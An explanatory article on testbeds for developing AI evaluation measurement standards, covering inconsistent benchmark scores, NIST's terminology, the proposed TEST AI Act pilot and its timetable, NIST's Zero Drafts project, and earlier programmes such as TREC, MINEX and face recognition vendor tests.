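# Testbeds for developing measurement standards for AI evaluation

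## Measurement standards, testbeds and the words used for them

A measurement standard for AI evaluation is an agreed way of measuring a property of an AI system, precise enough that a score means the same thing whoever produces it. A testbed is a controlled facility where people try candidate methods on real systems before anyone adopts them. Interest in both comes from the fact that two organisations can test the same model and report different scores, leaving readers no way to find out why.

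GPT-OSS-120B is a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone can run it. MultiChallenge is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that tests how well a model handles a conversation over several turns. NVIDIA reported a score of 58.29 for GPT-OSS-120B on MultiChallenge, while Scale AI, which owns the benchmark, lists 45.34 on its leaderboard. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report by a team under Tuo Zhao, gives both figures and notes that Scale AI revised the leaderboard's questions and its judge (the model that marks the answers) on 3 February 2026. The gap of thirteen points could therefore come from different questions, a different judge, different settings, or a fault in how one organisation ran the model, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

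*Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting experiments on AI agents, lists 22 such discrepancies. Among them are two scores for Meta's older LLaMA-65B that differ by 14.9 points on the same general-knowledge test, although the weights were identical. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported on the same metric in 181 groups, and in 94 of these the scores diverged by more than 5%. That share should be treated with caution because the groups are few, the threshold ignores chance variation, and the figure falls to 7.2% across all pairings with more than one reporter. More worryingly, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings that a second laboratory would need to run the test again.

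Developers add to the confusion when they compare their models with rivals. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, using language models to code them and a script to check the quotations. Developers had copied comparison scores from elsewhere in 22 of the reports and had re-run the rival models under a single set-up in only 8. A lead over a copied score may reflect a better model, a different procedure, or both.

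### What a measurement standard is

"Standard" has two established senses. In metrology, the science of measurement, a standard is a reference with a known value, such as a steel mass certified at one kilogram, against which a laboratory checks its balance. The reference can also be a material of certified composition or a certified set of data. In the other sense, a standard is a document, published by a standards body and agreed by consensus, that describes how to do something. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, has been writing these documentary standards for AI since 2017.

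In AI evaluation, a measurement standard is an agreed specification of what to measure, how to measure it, and how to report the result and its uncertainty. This is much closer to the documentary sense of the term, and a good specification may well become a documentary standard. Before then, it can exist as a shared method that several laboratories use and have checked.

AI evaluation has no real counterpart to the certified kilogram. The nearest thing is a fixed model with a known score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, describes staff trying to replicate known scores when they access a model through an outside hosting company. This is effectively calibration, though it isn't called that. Its weakness is that the known score came from the same sort of procedure as the new one, and GPT-OSS-120B has two known scores on MultiChallenge.

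The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, does much of the US work on this. It has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. Its centre for evaluating advanced AI started as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

NIST's workshop draft *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) has a short glossary that helps show where disagreements like the one over MultiChallenge arise. A metric is, loosely, a function that turns a system's outputs into a number or a category. A measurement method is the formal description of how to take the measurement. A measurement is the application of a metric to a system using a method, and an evaluation is the whole set of experiments, including their documentation, data, results and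 analysis. Two organisations can use the same metric, such as the percentage of answers marked correct, but different methods, so a measurement standard has to specify both.

The same draft takes the view that no single meaningful metric or method could serve for all of AI, so it plans work on the applications where the need is greatest. A programme of this kind will probably produce many narrow standards.

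### What a testbed is

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a bill that would set up a pilot programme of testbeds at NIST, defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies to judge their functionality, performance and security. The bill does not define "measurement standard", "rigorous", "transparent" or "replicable". The word "mechanism" makes the definition broad enough to include software. NIST's Dioptra, an open-source package for organising and running machine-learning experiments, began as such a testbed, with a focus on security.

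*Rigorous* testing means, at the least, that testers decide what to measure and how to treat awkward cases before seeing the results. Such cases are common. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each failed request up to three times and marked it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the scores it publishes routinely, it normally reruns the test until there are no errors. Both rules are defensible, but they can give different scores for the same model, so a rigorous method has to specify which one applies. OpenAI faced a similar question when technical problems limited it to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill.

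*Transparent* testing lets outsiders see how the testers got the result. Current practice is poor, especially among developers. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to re-run the test, and the developers' contained none. A transparent testbed can publish its full procedure and still withhold the test questions. In TrojAI, a programme on detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models, NIST scores detectors on data it keeps from the competing teams.

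*Replicable* testing is the most demanding of the three because it depends on things outside the tester's control. Another team needs the written method, the same version of the system and an equivalent way of running it. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. A second team using one of these companies would get a lower score and couldn't tell why from the written method.

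### Benchmarks, sandboxes and certification

People use "testbed" loosely, and its meaning overlaps with those of several related terms. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes them by the boundary each one sets and the evidence each one yields. The first three rows below follow that paper, and the fourth adds the certification laboratory.

| Arrangement | What it consists of | What people can learn from it | What it cannot show alone |
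|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed tasks, a protocol and a metric | How systems compare on one narrow property | Behaviour outside the protocol, or safety in use |
| Testbed | Infrastructure for experiments on a class of systems | What happens, repeatably, under stated conditions | Anything beyond the hardware, software and workload in the test |
| Regulatory sandbox | A legal framework for limited trials under supervision | How a system and the rules for it work out in a supervised pilot | Technical validity, or full compliance with the law |
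| Certification laboratory | Staff and equipment for applying an existing standard | Whether a product meets that standard | Whether the standard measures the right thing |

Suppose a government office wants a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefit. A list of 500 questions with an answer key is a benchmark. If the office gets permission to try the chatbot on real claimants for three months while a regulator watches, that is a regulatory sandbox, which the EU's AI Act provides for. A certification laboratory would come last, testing one vendor's chatbot against a finished standard and reporting a pass or a fail. Before that, the staff of a testbed would run the 500 questions on several chatbots, perhaps with several ways of marking, mainly to find out whether the questions and the marking are any good. They would also learn something about the chatbots.

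In computer security, "sandbox" also means an enclosure that restricts what an untrusted program can reach. A testbed for AI agents will usually contain this kind of sandbox, which has nothing to do with regulation.

### From draft method to standard

The U.S. Senate bill would have NIST demonstrate an "iterative process" in which testing advances measurement science and leads to standards, and people from government, industry and academia review the results.

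The work starts with the construct, the property the test is meant to measure. "Good at benefits questions" is too vague. It might mean giving correct advice on entitlement or knowing when to send a claimant to a human adviser, and a chatbot could do well at one and badly at the other. Once the team has chosen, it drafts a method that covers the questions, the instructions to the chatbot, the settings, the marking rule, and what to do when no answer comes back. These details vary even for simple tests. Epoch AI looked at four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Each had its own wording for the instructions, and the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1.

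Next the team tries the draft on several systems, because a fault may not show up on just one. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) to work through GPQA-Diamond properly. A team that drafted its method on a model that writes less might set a lower limit without noticing a problem, and then penalise GPT-OSS-120B for running out of space. The team also estimates the error, which is how much the score would change if it repeated the test or used a different set of similar questions. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference between systems.

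Then other laboratories repeat the work from the written method. The people who wrote the instructions are unlikely to notice what they left out, and some faults show up only when results are compared. When Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS through a range of hosts, one host did not receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the scores for low, medium and high effort came out the same. A laboratory using only that host could have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference.

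The others' findings lead to a revision of the wording or the construct itself, and the cycle repeats. Each revision needs its own version number. Otherwise, scores from different versions share a name but cannot be compared, which may be what happened with MultiChallenge. It makes sense to take a method to a standards body only once it has stopped changing much. In 2021, NIST likewise described methods as candidates for standardisation once they mature and become established.

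### Validity, repeatability and reproducibility

A method can fail in several ways, and each has a name.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. If the 500 benefits questions came word for word from the office's public website, a chatbot that had memorised the site would score well even if it could not advise anyone. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds in real use. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had idealised how the gripper gives under pressure.

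*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same laboratory measures again under the same conditions. Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond with different instructions and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores varied over a similar range when nothing had changed, so this spread is not good evidence that the instructions had an effect. Keeping conditions the same can also be difficult. Engineers at Anthropic observed anecdotally that pass rates on tests of AI agents varied with the time of day, probably because network delays vary with traffic, but they have not measured the effect.

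*Reproducibility* is agreement between results when different laboratories measure the same system by the same stated method. Two laboratories might run the same script on the same model but use different hosting companies, one of which cuts long answers short. Their scores would differ even though both followed the method as written. It is unclear whether the MultiChallenge gap is a failure of reproducibility, because NVIDIA and Scale AI may have used different questions or judges.

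A good result on one of these properties does not imply a good result on the others. Every laboratory could get the same score for a chatbot on the memorised questions, and that score would still not measure the quality of its advice.

### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

US federal documents now use "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order covers websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and it defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI. The TEST AI Act relies on the same section of the US Code, so what is being measured has not changed.

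Usage is still mixed. NIST's web page *SI measurement and evaluation* uses the new term in its title and most of its text, but it also mentions programmes that keep their old names, such as Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but a NIST paper on "SI evaluation" concerns ordinary AI systems, including fingerprint-matching software.

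## The proposed US pilot programme and the route from test results to a standard

The TEST AI Act of 2025 would create a federal pilot programme to draft, test and revise methods for evaluating AI. NIST would run it with the Department of Energy, which oversees the US national laboratories. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced the bill, S. 1633, on 7 May 2025, together with Democrats Dick Durbin and Peter Welch and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch. It has not become law, but it is a useful example because any standards body that sets up testbeds will have to decide who chooses the methods and how to tell whether the programme has worked.

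### What the bill requires

The pilot in the U.S. Senate bill is meant to assess the "feasibility and advisability" of developing measurement standards through testbeds. This is feasible if a testbed can produce a written method that other laboratories can follow to get matching results. It is advisable only if the method is worth the cost compared with alternatives, such as asking a committee of experts to write a standard around existing benchmarks. The bill does not provide for such a comparison, so the pilot as drafted would mostly test feasibility.

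The pilot covers only AI systems that federal agencies use. An agency can tell the testers what it uses a system for, which makes external validity easier to check, and as a customer it may be able to get access that an outside laboratory could not. Agencies can also buy the same commercial models as everyone else, so the pilot can still cover models used outside government. However, the bill does not require any agency to use the resulting standards.

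The first step is an agreement between the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, and the Energy Department. The agreement must give NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and resources, although the Secretary of Energy decides how much access is necessary. The two departments would review the agreement every two years.

Commerce then sets up a working group of at most ten members. Commerce, Energy and NIST each have a seat, and those three members choose representatives from companies and universities. The bill does not guarantee a seat for civil society or, more surprisingly, for an agency that would use the systems. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot serve.

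The working group writes a strategy that identifies the measurement standards it considers necessary. These must include standards for eight properties:

- reliability
- performance
- capability
- interpretability
- security, including the tendency to leak data
- privacy
- data bias
- bounds for applicability and use cases

The bill defines none of the eight, and some are closer to being measurable than others. A testbed could measure data leakage by planting invented personal records in a system and counting how many an attacker can extract. Interpretability, roughly how well people can understand why a system produced an output, has no agreed unit. The "bounds" describe where a system's results can be expected to hold, so they are not really a score. The strategy could reasonably cover all eight while the first testbed measures only one or two.

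The strategy must also contain a blueprint for developing the standards, the applications to start with, and metrics for judging the pilot itself. Commerce has to publish the strategy, and NIST then builds testbeds that follow it. The bill leaves open who picks the outside reviewers of the test results and whether NIST has to respond to the reviewers. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the test results, which is odd given that its definition of a testbed includes "transparent".

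Finally, NIST reports to Congress on its findings, on changes to the pilot, and on the money, staff and legislation that further work would need.

### The timetable

Most of the deadlines run from the completion of the previous step, but the one for the testbeds runs from the day the bill becomes law. If every step takes all the time it is allowed, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after enactment |
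|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Energy sign their agreement | 180 days from enactment | 180 |
| Commerce sets up the working group | 90 days from the signing | 270 |
| The working group completes its strategy | 1 year from its creation | 635 |
| NIST develops the testbeds | 2 years from enactment | 730 |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days from completing the first demonstration and the standards | No fixed date |

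This leaves about 95 days between the strategy and the testbeds, which have to follow it. If the departments signed their agreement more than 95 days late and the later steps again took their full time, the strategy would be finished after the testbeds were due.

Whether 95 days is enough depends on what NIST builds. It could probably adapt software it already has, such as Dioptra, in that time. It is much less likely that it could also recruit outside laboratories, arrange access to several commercial systems and write a first method. For comparison, NIST published an outline for an AI documentation standard in September 2025 and a first draft about ten months later, in July 2026, and that work needed no laboratory.

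NIST could start building the testbeds early, because its director or a deputy sits on the working group and would see the strategy taking shape. But the strategy might then end up describing whatever NIST had already started to build. A simple amendment making the testbeds due one year after the strategy would fix this, and would move the latest due date from day 730 to day 1,000.

The day-730 deadline applies to the testbeds, not to any finished standard. Even if NIST completed its first demonstration and the standards that day, Congress might not see a report until day 910, about two and a half years after enactment.

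### Money, measures of success and an end date

The bill authorises no money. NIST would tell Congress what funding the work needs only in its final report, after it had built and used the first testbed. By contrast, a bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 would establish NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for 2026. Without its own budget, the testbed pilot would have to draw on money that NIST or the Department of Energy needs for something else.

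The working group chooses the metrics for judging the pilot. NIST, Commerce and Energy run the pilot, hold three of the group's seats and select its other members, so they would have a large say in how Congress judges their own work. The strategy has to include the metrics, which helps because the group must choose them before most of the results come in. But nothing stops the group from choosing metrics that are easy to meet, such as the number of organisations that take part.

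The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a related bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would set up a separate testbed programme under NIST and the Department of Energy. Its metrics would cover whether the programme encourages collaboration and how it affects the use of AI in the public and private sectors. The programme could do well on both even if its laboratories kept getting different scores for the same model.

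The TEST AI Act also has no end date and no criterion for failure. The final report is due 180 days after NIST completes both the first demonstration and the development of measurement standards. If the testbeds never produced a usable standard, the report would arguably never fall due, and Congress would not be told that developing one had proved infeasible. A fixed date for the report would solve this.

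### What a stronger pilot would settle in advance

For the pilot to be a real test of the idea, the working group should make four decisions in its strategy before any testbed opens. They don't need to be in the law, where they would be hard to change. The office that wants a chatbot for questions about unemployment benefit is again the example.

The first application should be a specific task, such as giving correct advice on whether a claimant is entitled to unemployment benefit, rather than a broad category such as "government chatbots". A team can write questions and an answer key for a task that narrow, and an expert in benefits law can check them.

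The pilot might use five chatbots, including one open-weight model that every laboratory can run from identical files. It needs at least three laboratories, because if there were only two and they disagreed, nobody could tell from the scores which one had misread the method. More laboratories would give a better estimate of how much results typically vary between laboratories.

The target uncertainty determines much of the cost of the test because it sets the number of questions needed. Suppose a chatbot answers about 80% of questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those claimants might ask, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,500 questions. The target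 should reflect the decision the office has to make. An office that would change supplier only for a large improvement can use fewer questions.

The strategy could include criteria for failure. For example, it could state that the method has failed if laboratories' scores for the same chatbot still differ by more than five points after two rounds of revision. Without a limit like this, the team can always argue that one more revision will fix the method.

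A small addition to the pilot would help assess advisability. The pilot could give some laboratories only the 500 questions and answers, with the brief instructions that usually come with a benchmark, and give the others the full method from the testbed. If scores agreed as closely within the first group as within the second, the testbed would have added little, at least for reproducibility.

Probably nobody knows enough yet to set these numbers well, and the first targets may be too strict or too lenient. But the team can revise a published target and explain why, whereas Congress would learn very little from a target chosen after the results are in.

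### The bill in the previous Congress

The 2025 bill is a second attempt, following the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), which Luján introduced in October 2023. The original text of the earlier bill focused more on security than measurement. It called for testbeds, including a classified one if necessary, to support the development of AI guardrails and examine the risks of misuse, with particular attention to weapons of mass destruction.

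The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the bill's entire text and approved the new version on 31 July 2024. Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 17 December, without a written report, according to the timeline in The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*. The Congress ended a few weeks later and the bill went no further.

The committee's version centred on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and blue-teaming, in which they look for vulnerabilities and help the system's owner deal with them. It differs from the 2025 bill in several ways:

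| | Committee's version, 2024 | Bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the testbeds | Development, red-teaming and blue-teaming of AI systems | Developing measurement standards |
| Who runs the pilot | NIST and Energy jointly | NIST, in coordination with Energy |
| Who sets the measures of success | NIST and Energy, within a year of the start | The working group, in its strategy |
| Evaluation | Within three years, then every year | One report after the first demonstration |
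| End date | Seven years after enactment | None |

The 2025 bill has the better aim. Red-teaming finds faults in a particular system, while a measurement standard lets people compare systems and repeat the comparison later. But the sponsors dropped the regular evaluations and the end date, both of which any pilot needs. Putting these back would take only a few lines.

The committee's version would also have repealed an existing provision on AI testbeds in the law that governs NIST. The 2025 bill keeps that provision, so NIST probably does not need a new law to begin. It has started other evaluation work without one, including the AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The bill would add an obligation, deadlines and a firmer claim on the Department of Energy's resources.

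### Status and related bills

By June 2026 the U.S. Senate committee had held no hearing on the bill and published no report or amendment, and a status record from July still lists it as introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it a third time.

Several larger bills contain similar ideas, but none of those described here adopts the TEST AI Act's pilot. The closest is the Young–Cantwell bill, S. 3952, introduced on 26 February 2026. Its programme would draw on the national laboratories, other federal laboratories and private companies to run tests "in order to develop standards". The bill includes practical details that the TEST AI Act lacks. NIST and the Department of Energy would have to develop automated and reproducible tests where they can, design versions that need high, medium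 and low amounts of computing, and offer developers of large general-purpose models a voluntary test programme. They would evaluate the whole effort within three years and end it after seven. The bill's priority, though, is finding security vulnerabilities, and it has no counterpart to the working group's public strategy or the eight properties.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its section on testbeds has almost the same heading as the one in the Young–Cantwell bill. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed in October with principles for AI legislation that include federal testing, as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Congress clearly has some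 interest in federal AI testing, but there is less sign of interest in the narrower job of finding out which measurements are sound.

### Arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that neither agency could do the work alone. A one-page summary, the Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (2023), credits NIST with experience in managing AI risk and describes Energy as the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. This is a good reason to involve Energy in tests of the largest models. It matters less for a chatbot that an agency uses over the internet, because the supplier provides the computing.

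*Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025), the statement from Senator Durbin's office accompanying the 2025 bill, describes the bill as writing an existing collaboration between NIST and the Department of Energy into law. It also quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argues that organisations are using AI in high-stakes settings without independent oversight or clear standards. The bill could lead to clearer standards, but it gives nobody the power to oversee or block a system.

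Encode, another advocacy group, made a more specific case for the 2024 version, arguing that companies use the term "red-teaming" for very different exercises. One company might give a diverse group of experts full access to a model over several rounds, while another runs a single, time-limited round with a crowd of volunteers. Both can report that they have red-teamed the model, and outsiders usually can't see which kind of exercise it was. This is the same problem as two scores that share a benchmark's name, and it is a strong argument for an agreed method. The argument also applies to the 2025 bill, since security is one of the eight properties.

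Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* lists objections to the Young–Cantwell bill that largely also apply to the TEST AI Act. Taxpayers would pay for testbeds with no guarantee that companies would adopt the results, and voluntary measures might do too little about privacy and bias. The objection about adoption has some force. The government could address it by using the standards in its own purchasing, but the TEST AI Act doesn't commit it to do so.

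Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for detailed standards to be useful. NIST takes this view of testing methods in its current standards work. The objection applies less to a pilot than to a finished standard, because a pilot may end with the conclusion that it is too early for a standard.

### NIST's Zero Drafts project

The bill contains no procedure for turning a method that works in a testbed into a published standard. NIST has been testing one possible route since March 2025 in a separate pilot called Zero Drafts. A zero draft is a thorough preliminary text that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards body as a starting point for its committee.

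The project tries to meet two demands that are hard to reconcile. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, explains that people want some AI standards as soon as possible and also want a much wider range of experts to help write them. NIST therefore consults widely early on. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a draft, and revises it after more comments before submitting it.

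NIST took up two of the four topics it had originally offered. One is public documentation of AI models and datasets. The other, which is the one relevant to testbeds, is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

NIST released its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (the TEVV outline) in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September. Much of it defines terms that people use loosely. "Evaluation" is the broad term, and "testing" is a form of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A benefits chatbot could pass verification because it answers within ten seconds and cites the right web page, as its contract requires, but fail validation because claimants misunderstand its advice.

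The outline deliberately leaves out specific methods because, according to NIST, the field is developing too rapidly for technical detail. The standard would instead give organisations a framework for designing their own tests, and methods would appear mainly in an appendix, as an incomplete catalogue. The TEVV standard would therefore not suit the main product of a testbed, which is a detailed procedure with evidence that it works. A method for testing benefits chatbots would probably need its own standard, using the vocabulary of the TEVV document.

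Testbed results could still improve the framework. The outline would have evaluators report what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and how far those results generalise. It also warns that some objectives, including some aspects of ethical behaviour, may never be fully assessable in this way. A testbed could provide evidence of where those limits are, for example by showing that laboratories agree on a chatbot's accuracy but not on its interpretability.

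Industry groups welcomed the project. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, agreed with NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that rigorous testing is essential for trust. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the zero-draft process on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Their support suggests that companies would help write a voluntary framework, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a detailed method that might give their own products lower scores.

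The documentation topic reached its first full draft in July 2026 with *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with comments open until 16 September. For TEVV, however, NIST's project page still offered only an outline on 30 July 2026, a year after that outline came out. NIST has also published testing guidance separate from the TEVV zero draft. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes an August 2026 draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments.

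### From a US proposal to an international standard

NIST plans to submit the finished TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS/AI would decide whether to propose it to SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes AI standards for use across industries. SC 42 would then decide whether to take it on.

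If SC 42 accepts the proposal, experts from its member countries revise the text until they reach consensus. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that point. Its staff could still contribute, but with no more influence than a typical participant from a national delegation.

The new standard would join several existing ones. NIST modelled the structure of its outline on ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which covers the general concepts of software testing. Neither explains how to measure an AI model. More specific documents include ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report with guidelines for testing AI-based systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification for assessing how well machine-learning systems sort things into categories. Both were published before ChatGPT was released. NIST intends its framework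 to fit around current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, which leaves room for detailed methods from a testbed.

At the consensus stage, a committee can change a method after it has been tested. Suppose a testbed shows that five laboratories agree to within two points when they follow its procedure for benefits chatbots. A delegation then asks for a different marking rule, and the committee accepts the change as a compromise. The published standard now describes a procedure that no laboratory has tried, and the two-point figure no longer applies. To prevent this, the testbed would have to stay open while the committee works and retest any change that could affect the scores. The TEST AI Act does not provide for this, and under the Zero Drafts process, NIST's special role ends when the retesting would begin.

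## What earlier test programmes produced

Several fields have tried out measurement methods on real systems before or shortly after turning them into standards. Four useful examples are programmes in text search, biometrics, rescue robots and advanced materials. They differ considerably in how long they took and whether they led to a published standard.

### TREC and the comparison of search systems

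In the early 1990s, researchers had no good way to compare text search systems. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, and companies doubted that results from such a small collection would carry over to their own databases. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how DIALOG, an early online search service, hesitated to adopt promising academic techniques for this reason. Donna Harman of NIST had just built a collection of about 750,000 documents for DARPA, the US defence research agency. She persuaded DARPA to release it and fund a workshop, and about 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992.

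A TREC collection consists of documents, topics (descriptions of what someone wants to know) and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. The judgements take the most work. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging everything would take more than 26 million decisions. TREC instead used pooling, a method that the Cambridge researcher Karen Spärck Jones had proposed in the 1970s but could not get the money to try. For each topic, the organisers took the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of search results and merged them into a pool. An assessor judged every document in the pool, and any document outside it counted as irrelevant. This took 86,830 decisions, about 0.3% of the number needed to judge everything.

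A new kind of search system may find relevant documents that nobody judged, and score too low as a result. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on TREC-8. They ran three neural search systems and two conventional ones on the old documents, pooled the results with some from 1999 that had never contributed to a pool, and asked assessors to judge the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before. Only 158 were relevant. They then ranked all 134 sets of results twice, with the old judgements and with the expanded ones. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.993 on the main accuracy measure, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed, so only about 30 of the roughly 8,900 pairs changed order.

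Two of the three researchers work at NIST, which built the collection, and none of the neural systems had been tuned to these documents. Even so, the result is impressive for a collection two decades older than the systems. TREC-8 had advantages that a cheaper collection would lack. Its pools were deep and included 13 sets of results produced partly by hand, which contained relevant documents the automatic systems had missed.

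TREC ran in yearly rounds. Organisers settled the tasks, called tracks, in December, released data around March, collected results in August and met participants in November to discuss what had worked. They changed the method mostly by replacing whole tracks. The two original tracks had ended by 2000, and newer ones covered video, speech, genomics and legal search. TREC's influence came from researchers adopting its collections and measures rather than from a committee document. Of the 93 US researchers whom Rowe and colleagues surveyed, 66 had used its evaluation methods on other collections.

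NIST commissioned that survey to find out whether TREC was worth the money. The study put the cost from 1991 to 2009 at about $30 million and the benefit to researchers at $105 million to $153 million, in 2009 dollars. After discounting, each dollar spent returned between $3.35 and $5.07. The benefit figures come from researchers' own estimates of what TREC was worth to them, and 91 of the 93 had used its test collections, so the survey included almost no one who had managed without it. The ratio also excludes benefits to people who use search engines, so it could be too low. The survey is decent evidence that researchers valued TREC, but the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

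### Fingerprint and face recognition

With fingerprints, the standard came before the test. A fingerprint system usually stores a template rather than the image. The template lists the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. In 2004 a US standard, INCITS 378, set a common format for templates. NIST thought this would make possible a market in which one company's software could read another's templates. It then ran the Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX) to find out whether the format worked across companies. Fourteen companies submitted software, and NIST made 4.4 billion comparisons.

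The standard fingerprint template format worked less well than the companies' own formats. Grother (2006), in *Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX)*, gives results for single fingers, with each system set to accept 1% of impostors. NEC's software wrongly rejected 0.47% of genuine matches when it used NEC's own format, and 1.29% when it used standard templates made by NEC. When two other companies supplied the templates, the average rose to 2.83%, six times the rate with NEC's own format.

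Part of the problem was that companies followed the format but disagreed about where the minutiae were. A template could be a valid file and still record points that other companies' software would not have picked. The standard's written definition of a ridge ending's position allowed too many interpretations. By September 2006, the committee had drafted a revision with tighter guidance, including a minimum length of 0.02 inches for the lines that meet at the point. Grother concluded that any future standard for extracting minutiae should have testing built in.

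The INCITS 378 standard was still usable for some purposes. In *MINEX Performance and Interoperability of the INCITS 378 Fingerprint Template*, Grother, McCabe and colleagues (2006) found that with two fingers instead of one, the best matching software kept false rejections under 1% for templates from 13 of the 14 companies. They also found that companies good at making templates were not necessarily good at matching them, so the two needed separate certification. The test became permanent, and NIST now uses its third version to decide which products comply with the federal identity card programme.

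NIST's face recognition tests, which ran as the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 to July 2023, led to a standard more slowly. In the best-known report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined whether errors were more common for some demographic groups, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates, which measure how often an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor below 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces.

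This left the question of how to reduce many error rates to one number. For false positives, NIST now reports on 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. Suppose there were only four groups, and an algorithm produced 1, 1, 1 and 100 false positives per 100,000 comparisons. The worst rate is 3.9 times the ordinary average of the four rates, but 32 times their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), which is much less affected by the one large value. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the algorithm look much less even across groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST's 2022 draft favoured the geometric mean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page last updated in March 2025, still lists both versions alongside several other measures.

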